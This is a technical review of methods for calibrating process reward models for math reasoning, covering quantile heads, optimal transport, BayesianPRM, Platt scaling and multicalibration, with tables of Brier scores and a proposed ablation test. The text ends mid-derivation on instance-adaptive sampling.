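Park and colleagues' best-of-N results imply that they trained a separate calibrated PRM for each generator. The PRM sets each best-of-N budget from the question alone, so with raw scores every generator gets the same average of about 1.04 attempts per question on MATH500. After calibration, the average is different for every generator, ranging from about 15 attempts for Qwen-2.5-7B to about 41 for Llama-3.2-1B. A network with one set of weights can't give different outputs for the same input, and Park and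 colleagues describe no input that identifies the generator.

The same pattern holds for the other two PRMs tested, for a total of 18 calibrated models. *Distributional Process Reward Models* likewise uses a separate training run for each generator-PRM pair.

Some of the correction therefore comes from the choice of training data, not from the prefix. If Llama-3.2-1B fails most of its rollouts, its calibrated PRM will learn to predict lower probabilities even if it doesn't use subject or position. A uniform map fitted to the same rollouts would also make this part of the correction.

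Each calibrated PRM is also specific to the generator's sampling settings, and switching to a new generator requires about 640,000 more rollouts. A team could instead train one PRM for several generators by putting the generator's name in the prompt, but it would still need rollouts from each.

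## Calibration results across models and datasets

Park and colleagues tested the quantile head on MATH500, which resembles the MATH training questions they had calibrated on, and on the 60 AIME problems, which are much harder and played no part in calibration. Here are the Brier scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B for their six generators, with the median output as the calibrated score:

| Generator | MATH500, raw | MATH500, calibrated | AIME, raw | AIME, calibrated |
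|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.241 | 0.069 | 0.194 | 0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.205 | 0.121 | 0.227 | 0.041 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.154 | 0.127 | 0.330 | 0.073 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.101 | 0.082 | 0.289 | 0.072 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.161 | 0.089 | 0.385 | 0.078 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.148 | 0.083 | 0.414 | 0.069 |

Calibration lowers the error in all twelve cases. The reduction ranges from 18% for Qwen-2.5-1.5B to 71% for Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500, and from 75% to 99% on AIME. Every generator ends up with a lower error on AIME than on MATH500, even though all the calibration questions came from MATH. This is partly because the generators fail on most AIME problems, so a low prediction is usually accurate.

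### What a constant would score on AIME

Suppose we ignore the prefix and always predict the average success rate, *m*. The Brier score is then the variance of the empirical success rates. A rate *y* between 0 and 1 can't be smaller than its own square, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathbb{E}[y^2] - m^2 \le m - m^2 = m(1-m).$$

The variance reaches this ceiling when every prefix either always succeeds or always fails. To use the formula we need *m*, the average success rate over all test prefixes. Park and colleagues report only how often each generator solves a problem on a single attempt, so we have to assume that the two are close. (They can differ, because long solutions contribute more prefixes.)

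| Generator | Solved on one attempt, AIME | Ceiling on the constant's error | Error of the calibrated PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 9.3% | 0.085 | 0.073 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.9% | 0.081 | 0.072 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 7.8% | 0.072 | 0.078 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 14.1% | 0.121 | 0.069 |

The largest reduction in the study, from 0.1936 to 0.0029 for Llama-3.2-1B, therefore shows very little. Always answering 0 would score at most 0.0042.

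The constant prediction beats the calibrated PRM for Llama-3.1-8B and R1-Llama-8B. The R1-Llama-8B result is fragile because it would reverse if the average success rate over prefixes were 8.6% instead of 7.8%. The Llama-3.1-8B result would reverse if the average were 4.3% instead of 2.7%.

R1-Qwen-7B is the best case for the PRM, but even there we can't be sure it beats the constant prediction. The constant's error could be as high as 0.121, but if every prefix had the same 14% chance of success, it would be only about 0.015, all from rollout noise.

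However, this comparison unfairly favors the constant, because the constant uses the AIME success rate and the PRM had no AIME data. A constant taken from MATH500 would be 0.756 for R1-Qwen-7B, and its error on AIME would be at least (0.756 − 0.141)², or 0.38.

The calibrated PRM's predictions must have moved far from that value. The gap between the average prediction and the average success rate can't exceed the ECE, which for R1-Qwen-7B is 0.086 on MATH500 and 0.069 on AIME. So the PRM's average prediction was at least 0.67 on MATH500 and at most 0.21 on AIME. The PRM clearly separates AIME from the easier MATH500, but it is much less certain whether it also separates the AIME problems that a generator can solve from those it can't.

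On MATH500, the calibrated errors are 40% to 60% of the ceiling for a constant prediction, so the PRM probably distinguishes between prefixes there. Computing the variance of the success rates from the test data would show whether it does so on each dataset.

### Where the calibrated scores still go wrong

Park and colleagues describe the errors after calibration as having a mean near zero. Overestimates still make up 61% to 84% of the squared error on MATH500, depending on the generator. If the mean error is near zero, the remaining overestimates must be fewer than the underestimates but larger.

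The ECE falls in all twelve cases, though sometimes only slightly, as for Qwen-2.5-1.5B on MATH500, where it drops from 0.155 to 0.141. The ACE, which gives every bin the same weight, rises in two cases on MATH500, from 0.098 to 0.123 for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 0.110 to 0.113 for R1-Qwen-7B.

These two exceptions may not be real. In the published results, raw ACE on MATH500 equals raw ECE to four decimal places for all six generators. The two measures weight the bins differently, so they should agree only if the bins hold equal numbers of prefixes or have similar gaps. Neither is likely for scores that cluster near 1, and the two measures differ on AIME. One column may be a copy of the other, in which case we don't know whether ACE rose or fell.

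On AIME, Llama-3.1-8B has an ECE of 0.078 after calibration but an ACE of 0.399. Most of its prefixes must have low predictions that are about right, while a few have predictions that are far off. Since overestimates make up 86% of the squared error, those few are probably prefixes that nearly always fail but receive high predictions. The calibrated PRM's high predictions may therefore be unreliable for a weak generator on hard problems, even though the average error is small.

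### Comparison with uniform methods

In Park and colleagues' tests, the quantile head reduced the Brier score more than temperature scaling, isotonic regression or histogram binning did. The paper shows this comparison in charts without printed values. The other three methods, which apply one mapping to all problems, often helped with weak generators such as Llama-3.2-1B, for which lowering nearly every score is the right correction. They typically failed on AIME, as we would expect when the mix of problems changes.

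Park and colleagues repeated the test with two other PRMs: Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B, which was trained on rollout labels, and ReasonEval-7B, which also judges whether a step is redundant. The quantile head again did better than the uniform methods. They judged ReasonEval's raw scores to be fairly well calibrated and the Qwen PRM's to be poorly calibrated, but the Qwen PRM had the lowest error of the three after fine-tuning. A PRM's raw calibration error is therefore a poor guide to how well it can be calibrated, since its hidden states may contain information that isn't reflected in its score.

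### Conditional optimal transport

*Distributional Process Reward Models* (which shares an author, Greenewald, with Park and colleagues' paper) replaces quantile regression with conditional optimal transport. Optimal transport here means turning one distribution into another with the smallest total squared distance, where moving a value from *x* to *y* adds (*x* − *y*)² to the total. For example, moving 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 in order gives a total of 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.06. Moving 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.2 instead raises the total to 0.14. For single numbers, keeping the order always gives the smallest total.

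If the starting distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, its quantile at level τ is τ. The order-preserving map then sends τ to the target distribution's quantile at level τ, so the map is the target's quantile function. The transport is "conditional" because the map also depends on the PRM's hidden state *h*, so each prefix has its own quantile function.

To keep the quantiles in order, the method trains a network *g*(*u*, *h*) that is convex in *u*, and uses its slope as the map:

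$$T(u \mid h) = \frac{\partial g(u,h)}{\partial u}.$$

The slope of a convex function never decreases, so a higher quantile level can't get a lower prediction. If *g* = 0.3*u*² + 0.2*u* for some prefix, the slope is 0.6*u* + 0.2, and the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles are 0.26, 0.50 and 0.74. The same network gives every other quantile without retraining. Training alternates between *g* and a second convex network, with losses derived from the dual form of the transport problem.

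The paper gives the PRM's raw scores as the starting distribution, but the map is a quantile function only if that distribution is uniform. The final hidden state *h* also determines the raw score, so each *h* would have only one value to transport, and no map can spread a single value into a distribution. The implementation behind the released results may be sensible, but the paper's description doesn't fully explain it.

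The baseline for comparison is a linear layer trained by quantile regression on the PRM's frozen hidden states. The table gives the Brier score averaged over the same six generators, and the paper's own figures for the average percentage change per generator:

| PRM and problems | Raw | Quantile baseline | Change | Optimal transport | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH | 0.239 | 0.173 | −24.7% | 0.126 | −43.6% |
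| Qwen, AIME | 0.576 | 0.297 | −46.9% | 0.205 | −65.9% |
| ReasonEval, MATH | 0.235 | 0.177 | −21.4% | 0.171 | −18.0% |
| ReasonEval, AIME | 0.548 | 0.337 | −36.3% | 0.294 | −43.8% |
| Shepherd, MATH | 0.166 | 0.192 | +15.8% | 0.151 | −5.8% |
| Shepherd, AIME | 0.217 | 0.324 | +62.4% | 0.331 | +52.2% |

With the Qwen PRM, optimal transport is well ahead of the baseline. With Shepherd, both methods make the AIME scores much worse.

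The baseline is less erratic than it looks from the percentages. On AIME, its final error is about 0.30 to 0.34 for all three PRMs, which is lower than the starting error for Qwen and ReasonEval (above 0.5) but higher than for Shepherd (0.217).

*Distributional Process Reward Models* says that optimal transport reduces the error except where the PRM is already well calibrated. That fits the Shepherd results, but not cases such as ReasonEval scoring Qwen-2.5-7B on AIME, where optimal transport raised an already bad raw Brier score from 0.453 to 0.547. Sensitivity to a change of problems, which the paper also lists as a limitation, seems the better explanation.

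The advantage over the baseline may not come from transport. The transport networks are nonlinear and had their learning rates and layer sizes tuned, while the baseline is a single linear layer. A nonlinear network of similar size trained with the pinball loss would have been a fairer comparison. Scoring the baseline by its median also put it at a disadvantage.

### Why the two papers' numbers aren't comparable

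Park and colleagues found that the quantile head improved all three PRMs, testing on questions separate from the training data. In the Shepherd comparison, the baseline trained only a linear layer, and its MATH results come mostly from questions it had trained on. The Shepherd results are therefore not clear evidence of a failure to replicate.

The raw scores also differ between the two papers. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, the Qwen PRM has a raw Brier score of 0.716 in *Distributional Process Reward Models* and 0.414 in Park and colleagues' paper. Nearly all of this error is overestimation, so the PRM's average score is roughly the raw ECE plus the success rate of 0.14, or about 0.91 in the first paper and 0.65 in the second. The same PRM can't give such different averages on the same text, so either the prefixes or the score extraction method must have differed.

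The papers also differ on which PRM is well calibrated before any adjustment. Park and colleagues single out ReasonEval, but in *Distributional Process Reward Models* its raw error is about as large as the Qwen PRM's, and Shepherd's is by far the smallest. ReasonEval judges both validity and redundancy, so the two papers may have combined its outputs into a single score in different ways.

The baseline also appears to have been poorly trained. For Llama-3.2-1B on the MATH questions, its pinball loss with the Qwen PRM was 0.177, although it had trained on most of these questions. Predicting 0 for every quantile gives a loss of τ times the success rate at level τ, which averages to half the success rate over the paper's 11 levels. That would be 0.113 if the success rate were 0.226, as it was on MATH500. A linear layer can predict 0 everywhere by ignoring its inputs, so training must have stopped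 well short of the best solution, unless the generator's success rate on these questions was above 0.35.

A constant prediction is also hard for both methods to beat on AIME. Assuming the same success rates apply, the baseline and optimal transport have errors above the earlier table's ceiling for a constant with every PRM and generator. Optimal transport's largest reduction, from 0.449 to 0.018 for Llama-3.2-1B with the Qwen PRM, still leaves an error more than four times that of always predicting 0. On this evidence, neither method transferred from MATH to AIME nearly as well as Park and colleagues' fine-tuned PRM did.

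### An ensemble that favours low predictions

Qiao and colleagues ran the only direct comparison of quantile regression, uniform recalibration and their own method, BayesianPRM. BayesianPRM attaches 20 small output networks, or heads, to one language model. Each head also includes a random network that stays fixed during training, which keeps the heads from all learning the same function. The final score is a weighted average of the heads' predictions.

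For a prefix with *K* successes in *N* rollouts, the weight of each head is

$$w_m \propto \underbrace{\big[r_m^{K}(1-r_m)^{N-K}\big]^{1/\beta_1}}_{\text{fit to the rollouts}} \times \underbrace{e^{-r_m/\beta_2}}_{\text{shift to low predictions}}.$$

For new prefixes, the weighting network estimates the first factor. Qiao and colleagues set both β₁ and β₂ to 0.05. To see the effect of the second factor, take three heads with equal weights before the shift:

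| Predictions of the heads | Plain average | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The correction is large when the heads disagree and zero when they agree. This suits unfamiliar problems, where disagreement is a sign that the PRM lacks relevant training data. It is less suited to generator mismatch, the problem Qiao and colleagues introduced it to address. On a familiar kind of problem, all the heads may agree on 0.90 because the labelling generator succeeded 90% of the time. A weaker generator's prefix will then keep its inflated score, because no choice of weights can push the result below the lowest head's prediction.

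In practice, both factors helped. Removing either one worsened all four calibration measures on MathVision, the hardest of their four image-based benchmarks.

Qiao and colleagues ran two sets of tests with InternVL3-8B as the generator. In the first, the PRMs learned only from the original training labels, which came from older InternVL2.5 models. In the second, they held out 20% of the training data and relabelled it with 16 rollouts per example from InternVL3-8B itself. They then used this calibration set to fine-tune a PRM by quantile regression, to fit the three uniform methods, and to train BayesianPRM's weighting network. The results below are averages over the four benchmarks and three training runs:

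| Method | Labels from the generator in use | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PRM | No | 0.209 | 0.257 |
| BetaPRM | No | 0.225 | 0.286 |
| BayesianPRM | No | 0.173 | 0.186 |
| Histogram binning | Yes | 0.279 | 0.297 |
| Temperature scaling | Yes | 0.260 | 0.290 |
| Isotonic regression | Yes | 0.237 | 0.280 |
| Quantile regression | Yes | 0.167 | 0.187 |
| BayesianPRM | Yes | 0.123 | 0.126 |

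Qiao and colleagues found that quantile regression had a 30% lower Brier score than isotonic regression, the best uniform method. This is the strongest independent support for Park and colleagues' main claim, because they used a different PRM, a different generator and problems that include images. Qiao and colleagues had to write their own image-capable version of the method, starting from the released code.

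All three uniform methods did worse than the standard PRM with no correction. A likely cause is the change of problems between training and the benchmarks. According to the original labels, most steps in the training data were likely to lead to a correct answer, while InternVL3-8B fails on at least a third of the questions in each benchmark. The uniform methods also started from a PRM trained on 80% of the data, while the standard PRM in the table was trained on all of it, but this difference probably matters little.

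On these benchmarks, BetaPRM's mean predictions were also slightly less well calibrated than the standard PRM's.

The two BayesianPRM rows differ mainly in the source of the labels for the held-out 20%. The Brier score fell from 0.173 to 0.123 when the labels came from the generator in use, so part of the error in the first row probably comes from generator mismatch.

BayesianPRM beat quantile regression on every benchmark, but some of the gap may come from how the outputs were scored. The Brier score favours a mean, which BayesianPRM outputs, and Qiao and colleagues may have scored the median of the quantile outputs, as Park and colleagues did. They left out optimal transport because its code was not public. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the generator, they repeated only the tests without a calibration set, and BayesianPRM again had a lower average Brier score than the standard PRM (0.221 against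 0.249).

### When two parameters are enough

Uniform recalibration failed on AIME and on the image benchmarks, and both cases involved a change of problems. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* shows how well a simple correction can work without such a change. FuturixAI, the company behind the paper, built a 26-billion-parameter language model that answers a multiple-choice question with a probability for each option. One test asked the model whether a given step of a solution was correct, using 3,400 solutions from ProcessBench with 16,548 steps labelled by people.

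For judgments of final answers, the paper calibrates the model with Platt scaling, which has two fitted parameters. The step-level test presumably uses the same correction, though the paper doesn't restate it there. Each method got 100 "labels", which here means 100 labelled solutions, or roughly 490 steps:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuturixAI's decision model | 0.073 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
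| Ordinary language-model judge | 0.211 | 0.015 | 0.058 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | not given | 0.012 | 0.051 |

The last row is the most relevant because it covers the PRM that Park and colleagues calibrated. After their fine-tuning, its ECE on MATH500 was still between 0.086 and 0.152.

The two results don't conflict, because *Calibrated Decision Rewards* predicts whether a step is correct, not whether the generator will eventually succeed. Its calibration and test solutions also came from random halves of the same benchmark, so the mix of problems stayed the same. The low ECE doesn't come from near-constant predictions, since the Qwen PRM scored a randomly chosen correct step higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 95% of the time.

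How well a two-parameter map transfers to new kinds of problems depends on the model. In the paper's tests on final answers, a map fitted on MATH lowered the decision model's ECE on four other kinds of task, for example from 0.118 to 0.088 on graduate-level science questions. The same procedure raised the ordinary judge's ECE on all four, from 0.199 to 0.300 in the worst case. On code, the decision model's ECE was still 0.142 with the MATH map, and refitting the two parameters on 100 labelled programs lowered it to 0.090.

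## Do task category and step position explain the improvement?

Park and colleagues give their explanation in one sentence of the main text and another in the appendix. They write that uniform methods fall short, while fine-tuning can use context such as "question categories and the position of the current reasoning step". They offer no experiment to support this. Their ablation studies vary two settings of the sampling rule, and their error tables have no breakdown by subject, difficulty or step. They don't mention category or position as a reason for the improvement in their NeurIPS abstract.

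Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Raw scores are wrong by different amounts in different categories and at different step positions.
2. A uniform map cannot correct for these differences.
3. The retrained network can.
4. Therefore these differences explain why the retrained network has a lower error than a uniform map.

### Checking the premises

Raw calibration error clearly differs between source datasets, but nobody has published figures for subjects within a dataset. Nobody has directly measured the effect of step position either, though the martingale argument implies that success probabilities spread out as a solution goes on. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) offers one hint from work on AI agents. It cites a report in which uncertainty had predictive value only near the end of a task, but this evidence is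 second-hand and not about mathematics.

The claim about uniform maps is true only for prefixes that share a raw score. If every geometry prefix scored 0.6 and every algebra prefix 0.9, one map could correct both subjects. Uniform maps are most limited before the first step, where the Qwen PRM gives nearly every question a score of at least 0.99.

The sampling budgets provide some evidence that the retrained network can track differences between categories. On MATH500, the calibrated PRM assigned about four times as many attempts to questions at difficulty level 5 as to those at level 1. These levels are not part of the network's input, so it must have extracted some information about difficulty from the text. The budgets also differ between datasets. For Qwen-2.5-7B, they averaged 58 attempts per AIME question and 15 per MATH500 question.

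Step position can't have produced any of this, because the PRM sets these budgets at position 0. The budgets also don't show whether the network treats algebra differently from geometry. Park and colleagues have decent evidence that the network distinguishes categories if "question categories" includes difficulty levels, but none if it means subjects.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if we grant all three premises. Fine-tuning gave the PRM new labels, a new target and many more trainable weights than a uniform map has, and any of these could have lowered the error.

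### Other explanations for the lower error

Each calibrated PRM learns from a single generator's rollouts, so it could improve just by learning how much the raw scores overestimate that generator on average. We can put a limit on this explanation. Subtracting a constant from every score lowers the Brier score by at most the square of the average error, and the average error can't exceed the ECE. For the Qwen PRM on MATH500, that gives:

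| Generator | Actual reduction in Brier score | Most a constant shift could remove | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.172 | 0.078 | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.084 | 0.056 | 67% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.027 | 0.024 | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.019 | 0.010 | 51% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.073 | 0.017 | 24% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.065 | 0.012 | 18% |

For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the generator's average could account for nearly all of the improvement over the raw score. For the two R1 models, most of it must come from something else. (These limits depend on the published ECE figures for MATH500, which are in some doubt because they match the ACE figures exactly.)

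A uniform map fitted to the same rollouts also learns the generator's average, so that average can't easily explain the quantile head's advantage over uniform recalibration. In Park and colleagues' tests, the quantile head still had a lower error than all three uniform methods.

Extra trainable capacity is a more serious alternative explanation. But a function of the raw score alone gives the same output for every prefix with the same score, however many weights it has, so extra weights can help substantially only by using more information from the prefix. That information could be something other than task category or step position, such as a sign error that the raw score missed.

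Capacity seems to matter once the prefix is available. In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, the optimal-transport networks did better than the linear quantile layer with the Qwen PRM. Both used the same frozen hidden states, so access to context can't explain the difference. But capacity may not be the only cause, because the training losses and the choice between median and mean also differed.

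Fine-tuning may also have helped by teaching the PRM a new task, estimating the probability of success. The Qwen PRM had learned to judge steps, so the 0.99 it gave a question before any steps were written was not an estimate of success, and context could not have corrected it. Training on success rates would help such a PRM even if all problems came from one subject.

The other two PRMs suggest that this explains at most part of the improvement. Math-Shepherd was trained on rollouts, and its raw scores led to an average of 5.5 attempts per MATH500 question, compared with 1.04 for the Qwen PRM. That fits the changed-task explanation. But ReasonEval evaluates steps, like the Qwen PRM, and its raw scores led to 4.9 attempts. The quantile head also beat the uniform methods on Math-Shepherd, whose original training target was already related to eventual success.

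### Difficulty or progress through the solution?

The network may also have learned how hard each question is and little about what happens after the first step. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) has a result that separates these two abilities. The paper studies how a language model's confidence should change as it gets different subsets of the evidence for a question, but the algebra applies equally to prefixes. Take *m* prefixes of one question, let *e*ₛ be the prediction minus the success probability for prefix *s*, and let *ē* be the average of these errors. Then

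$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_s e_s^2 = \underbrace{\bar e^{\,2}}_{\text{error about the question}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_s (e_s-\bar e)^2}_{\text{error about changes}}.$$

The error about changes is zero only if the prediction rises and falls by the same amounts as the success probability. Suppose a solution goes wrong, with success probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 at three steps. A network that captures only the question's difficulty might predict the average, 0.4, at every step. Its error about the question is zero, but its error about changes is 0.047.

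*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* points out that calibration constrains only the error about the question. A PRM could therefore have an excellent ECE while ignoring everything the generator writes. Calculating the error about the question and the error about changes before and after fine-tuning would show how much of the improvement came from rating questions. If the error about changes also fell, the PRM would have learned something about progress, although it could have learned this from the content of the steps rather than their position.

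### What calibration training teaches

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what a network learns when it is trained to predict success. They fine-tuned ten language models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Like Park and colleagues, they used LoRA and a linear output passed through a sigmoid. They kept whole categories out of training, so a model might train on some medical topics and then be tested on ophthalmology without having trained on it.

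On the held-out categories, the correlation between predicted and true accuracy averaged 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the models' stated confidence before training. This is a success by the usual standards, but Yax and colleagues then examined what the predictions were based on.

One study compared accuracy, the probability a model gives to the correct option, with output consistency, which measures how concentrated its probabilities are on any one option. A model that puts 95% on a wrong answer has high consistency and very low accuracy. On held-out medical topics, one model's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It gave high ratings to many questions that it almost always got wrong.

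Arithmetic gave the opposite result, with the same model's predictions correlating more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The held-out category was easy multiplication, and the training set included easy addition and harder multiplication, so the test questions were fairly close to the training data. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medical questions, their predictions again tracked consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely the predictions followed consistency rather than accuracy.

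So the models learned how well they performed on particular kinds of question, but this knowledge did not carry over to other kinds. That supports a modest version of Park and colleagues' explanation. A PRM fine-tuned on 500 MATH questions could well learn corrections specific to geometry or number theory, and these would probably work on MATH500, which has the same subjects.

It makes the same explanation less plausible for AIME. Output consistency transferred to new domains because a model can read it from its own internal state. A PRM has no access to the generator's internal state, so it has to learn from examples how a different model performs, and accuracy learned from examples is what failed to transfer. The improvement on AIME more likely comes from something broad, such as predicting low success for problems that look hard. (The comparison is loose. The questions in this study needed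 no written reasoning, and the models predicted their own accuracy instead of another model's.)

Each of Park and colleagues' calibrated PRMs was trained on data from one generator and one dataset. Wider training data might make the corrections apply more broadly. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) describes a calibrator trained for use on language models and tasks it had never seen. The paper checks whether each unseen pair of model and dataset has a pattern of confidence and accuracy similar to those in training. According to the paper, three models and ten datasets give adequate coverage.

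### A test on the public data

Park and colleagues' published data are enough for a direct test. MATH lists a subject and a difficulty level for each question, and the step position is a matter of counting. The test would compare five calibrators, here with invented results:

| Calibrator | Brier score on held-out questions |
|---|---|
| Raw score alone | 0.120 |
| Raw score and subject | 0.112 |
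| Raw score and step position | 0.117 |
| Raw score, subject and step position | 0.108 |
| Full fine-tuned network | 0.080 |

In this example, the network improves on the raw score alone by 0.040, and subject and position together account for 0.012 of that, or 30%. The rest would have to come from other information in the prefix. A share near 100% would support Park and colleagues' explanation, and a share near zero would refute it.

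The four small calibrators have to be flexible enough to fit curves and interactions, or a poor result might only mean that the formula was too rigid. All five calibrators should train on squared error and output a mean, so that neither the loss nor the difference between median and mean affects the comparison. Rollout noise adds the same expected amount to every Brier score, so that amount cancels when we subtract one score from another.

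We could test on all 500 questions by dividing them into five sets of 100 and testing on each set after training on the other four. We would then compare errors overall, within each subject, and within each range of step positions, because an overall average could hide that a calibrator improves algebra but makes geometry worse. We should compute error bars by resampling whole questions, since errors on prefixes of the same question tend to be correlated.

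Some additions would deal with the rival explanations:

- Replacing subject with difficulty level would show whether "category" mostly means difficulty.
- A network that reads only the question, and gives the same prediction at every step, would show how much of the improvement needs no solution text at all.
- Leaving one subject out of training entirely would test how local the corrections are. If the network's advantage on geometry survives with no geometry in training, it didn't depend on learning about geometry.
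- Giving the full network the subject and step number as extra inputs would show whether it had missed anything useful in them.

The published data also include AIME prefixes, which could serve as a new dataset. Labeling the 60 problems by subject would take an afternoon, but dividing so few problems among several subjects would give very noisy estimates. A larger set of hard problems with subject labels would be better, though it would need new rollouts.

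Even a result near 100% would show only that category and position are sufficient for the improvement, because the network might achieve it using other information. We could test whether it uses step position by merging pairs of neighbouring steps, which turns a ten-step prefix into a five-step prefix with the same content. The generator's chance of success should hardly change, which a few rollouts could confirm. If the PRM's prediction moved much closer to its usual value for step 5, the network would be relying on the number of steps.

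### One calibrator for each group

If category and position do matter, a team could use them explicitly, most simply by fitting a separate uniform map for each group of prefixes. Seven MATH subjects and ten bands of step positions make 70 groups. Dividing 500 questions evenly among them, with each question counted once, leaves about seven per group, far too few to fit a curve.

That count is too low because one question can supply prefixes to several position bands. Each question has eight solutions. If every solution has 20 steps, each question supplies 16 prefixes to each of the ten bands, so an average group has all 71 questions in its subject and about 1,140 prefixes.

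But 1,140 is too optimistic, since the 16 prefixes from one question resemble each other. If errors on two prefixes of the same question have correlation ρ, then *n* questions with *k* prefixes each are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent prefixes. With *n* = 71, *k* = 16 and ρ = 0.5, that is about 134. It falls to 71 when ρ = 1, because further prefixes of a question then add nothing. The effective size of each group is therefore probably closer to a hundred than to either seven or a thousand. Late bands have fewer questions because many solutions finish early, and some subjects are rarer than others.

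The groups aren't independent either. All ten algebra bands contain the same 71 or so questions, so if these happen to be unusually hard, the estimates for every algebra band will be off in the same direction. This makes subjects harder to compare than positions. Suppose a question's average error in a band has a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions, and a correlation of 0.8 between two bands. The difference between two subjects then has a standard error of 0.050. The difference between two bands of the same subject has a standard error of only 0.022, because the bands share much of each question's error, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

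Small groups can borrow strength from the rest of the data. Let *d* be the PRM's average overestimate across all prefixes and $d_g$ the overestimate in group *g*. A pooled estimate is

$$\hat d_g = w_g d_g + (1-w_g)\,d, \qquad w_g = \frac{a}{a+b/n_g},$$

where *a* is the variance of the true overestimate between groups, *b* is the variance between questions within a group, and $n_g$ is the number of questions in the group. The more questions a group has, the more its own data count.

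If *a* = 0.05² and *b* = 0.3², and the overestimate is 0.20 overall but 0.40 in one group, the pooled estimate for that group is 0.33 when it has 71 questions and 0.24 when it has ten. The estimate is lower with ten questions because the average of a smaller group is more likely to reach 0.40 by chance. Full calibration curves can be pooled the same way, by shrinking each group's coefficients towards the overall ones.

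### Multicalibration

Separate maps require each prefix to belong to exactly one group. Multicalibration, an idea from research on algorithmic fairness, allows groups to overlap. It asks for a single predictor *f* that is calibrated within every group on a list. For each group *g* and each predicted value *v*, the condition is

$$\Pr(x\in g,\ f(x)=v)\;\cdot\;\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,p-f(x)\mid x\in g,\ f(x)=v\,]\,\bigr| \le \varepsilon,$$

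where *x* is a prefix, *p* its success probability and ε a small tolerance. The first factor is the share of all prefixes that the condition covers, so the predictor has more room for error where there are few prefixes.

The usual algorithm repairs one violation at a time. Suppose 2% of all prefixes are geometry prefixes with a prediction of 0.8, and their average success rate is 0.5. The algorithm lowers those predictions to 0.5, then searches for another violation, perhaps among early prefixes of all subjects. It repeats this until no violation exceeds the tolerance.

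A later repair can partly undo an earlier one, but the process must end. Shifting a share *r* of the prefixes by their average error δ lowers the Brier score on the fitting data by *r*δ², here 0.02 × 0.09 = 0.0018. If the Brier score starts at 0.10 and every repair lowers it by at least that much, there can be at most 55 repairs.

For PRMs, the list could contain seven subjects and ten position bands, which is 17 overlapping groups instead of 70 separate ones. But checking only these 17 groups can miss errors that depend on the combination of subject and position. Suppose predictions are 0.1 too high for early geometry and late algebra, and 0.1 too low for late geometry and early algebra. If the four groups are equally large and have the same predictions, the errors cancel within geometry, algebra, early steps and late steps. Adding the 70 combinations to the list would catch these errors,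 but would again require more data.

Multicalibration also works as a last stage after fine-tuning. The algorithm can start from the quantile head's predictions and correct only the groups where they are still wrong, so it keeps whatever else the network learned from the text. If no groups needed correction on new questions, that would be good evidence that the network had already accounted for subject and position.

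There is a version for quantiles, which applies to the lower quantile directly. For a predicted quantile $\hat Q_\tau$, it requires

$$\Pr\bigl(p\le \hat Q_\tau(x)\mid x\in g,\ \hat Q_\tau(x)=v\bigr)\approx\tau$$

for every group *g* and value *v*. Park and colleagues' own coverage guarantee holds only on average over all prefixes, so it could be too generous for geometry and too strict for algebra. If 25% of geometry prefixes with a predicted 10% quantile of 0.30 have success rates at or below 0.30, the algorithm lowers the prediction until only about 10% do. Each such repair lowers the pinball loss, just as each repair of a mean lowers the squared error.

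Rollout labels make the 10% quantile hard to calibrate. With eight rollouts, a success rate can take only nine values, so the share of labels below a prediction moves in jumps and may never equal 10%. The labels also vary more than the success probabilities they estimate, which pushes the repaired quantile too low. Estimating a tail quantile also takes more data than estimating an average. If we count each of 71 questions once, only about seven fall below the 10% quantile, and the estimated share has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points even before we divide the group by predicted value.

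Adding questions would help far more than adding rollouts for the same questions. One solution to each of 4,000 MATH questions would need the same 640,000 rollouts as eight solutions to each of 500. An average subject would then have 571 questions instead of 71. Each group of one subject and one position band would be equivalent to at least 571 independent prefixes, compared with about 134 in the earlier example.

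## Using the lower quantile to decide how many solutions to sample

If a PRM can estimate how likely the generator is to solve a question, the generator can write a few solutions to an easy question and many to a hard one. Park and colleagues call this instance-adaptive scaling (IAS). They applied it to best-of-N, where the PRM sets the number of solutions before the generator starts, and to beam search, where it adjusts the number during generation.

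### From a probability to a number of samples

Suppose each solution is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *N* solutions are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so at least one is correct with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. We want this to be at least some target *C*, which means (1 − *p*)ᴺ ≤ 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

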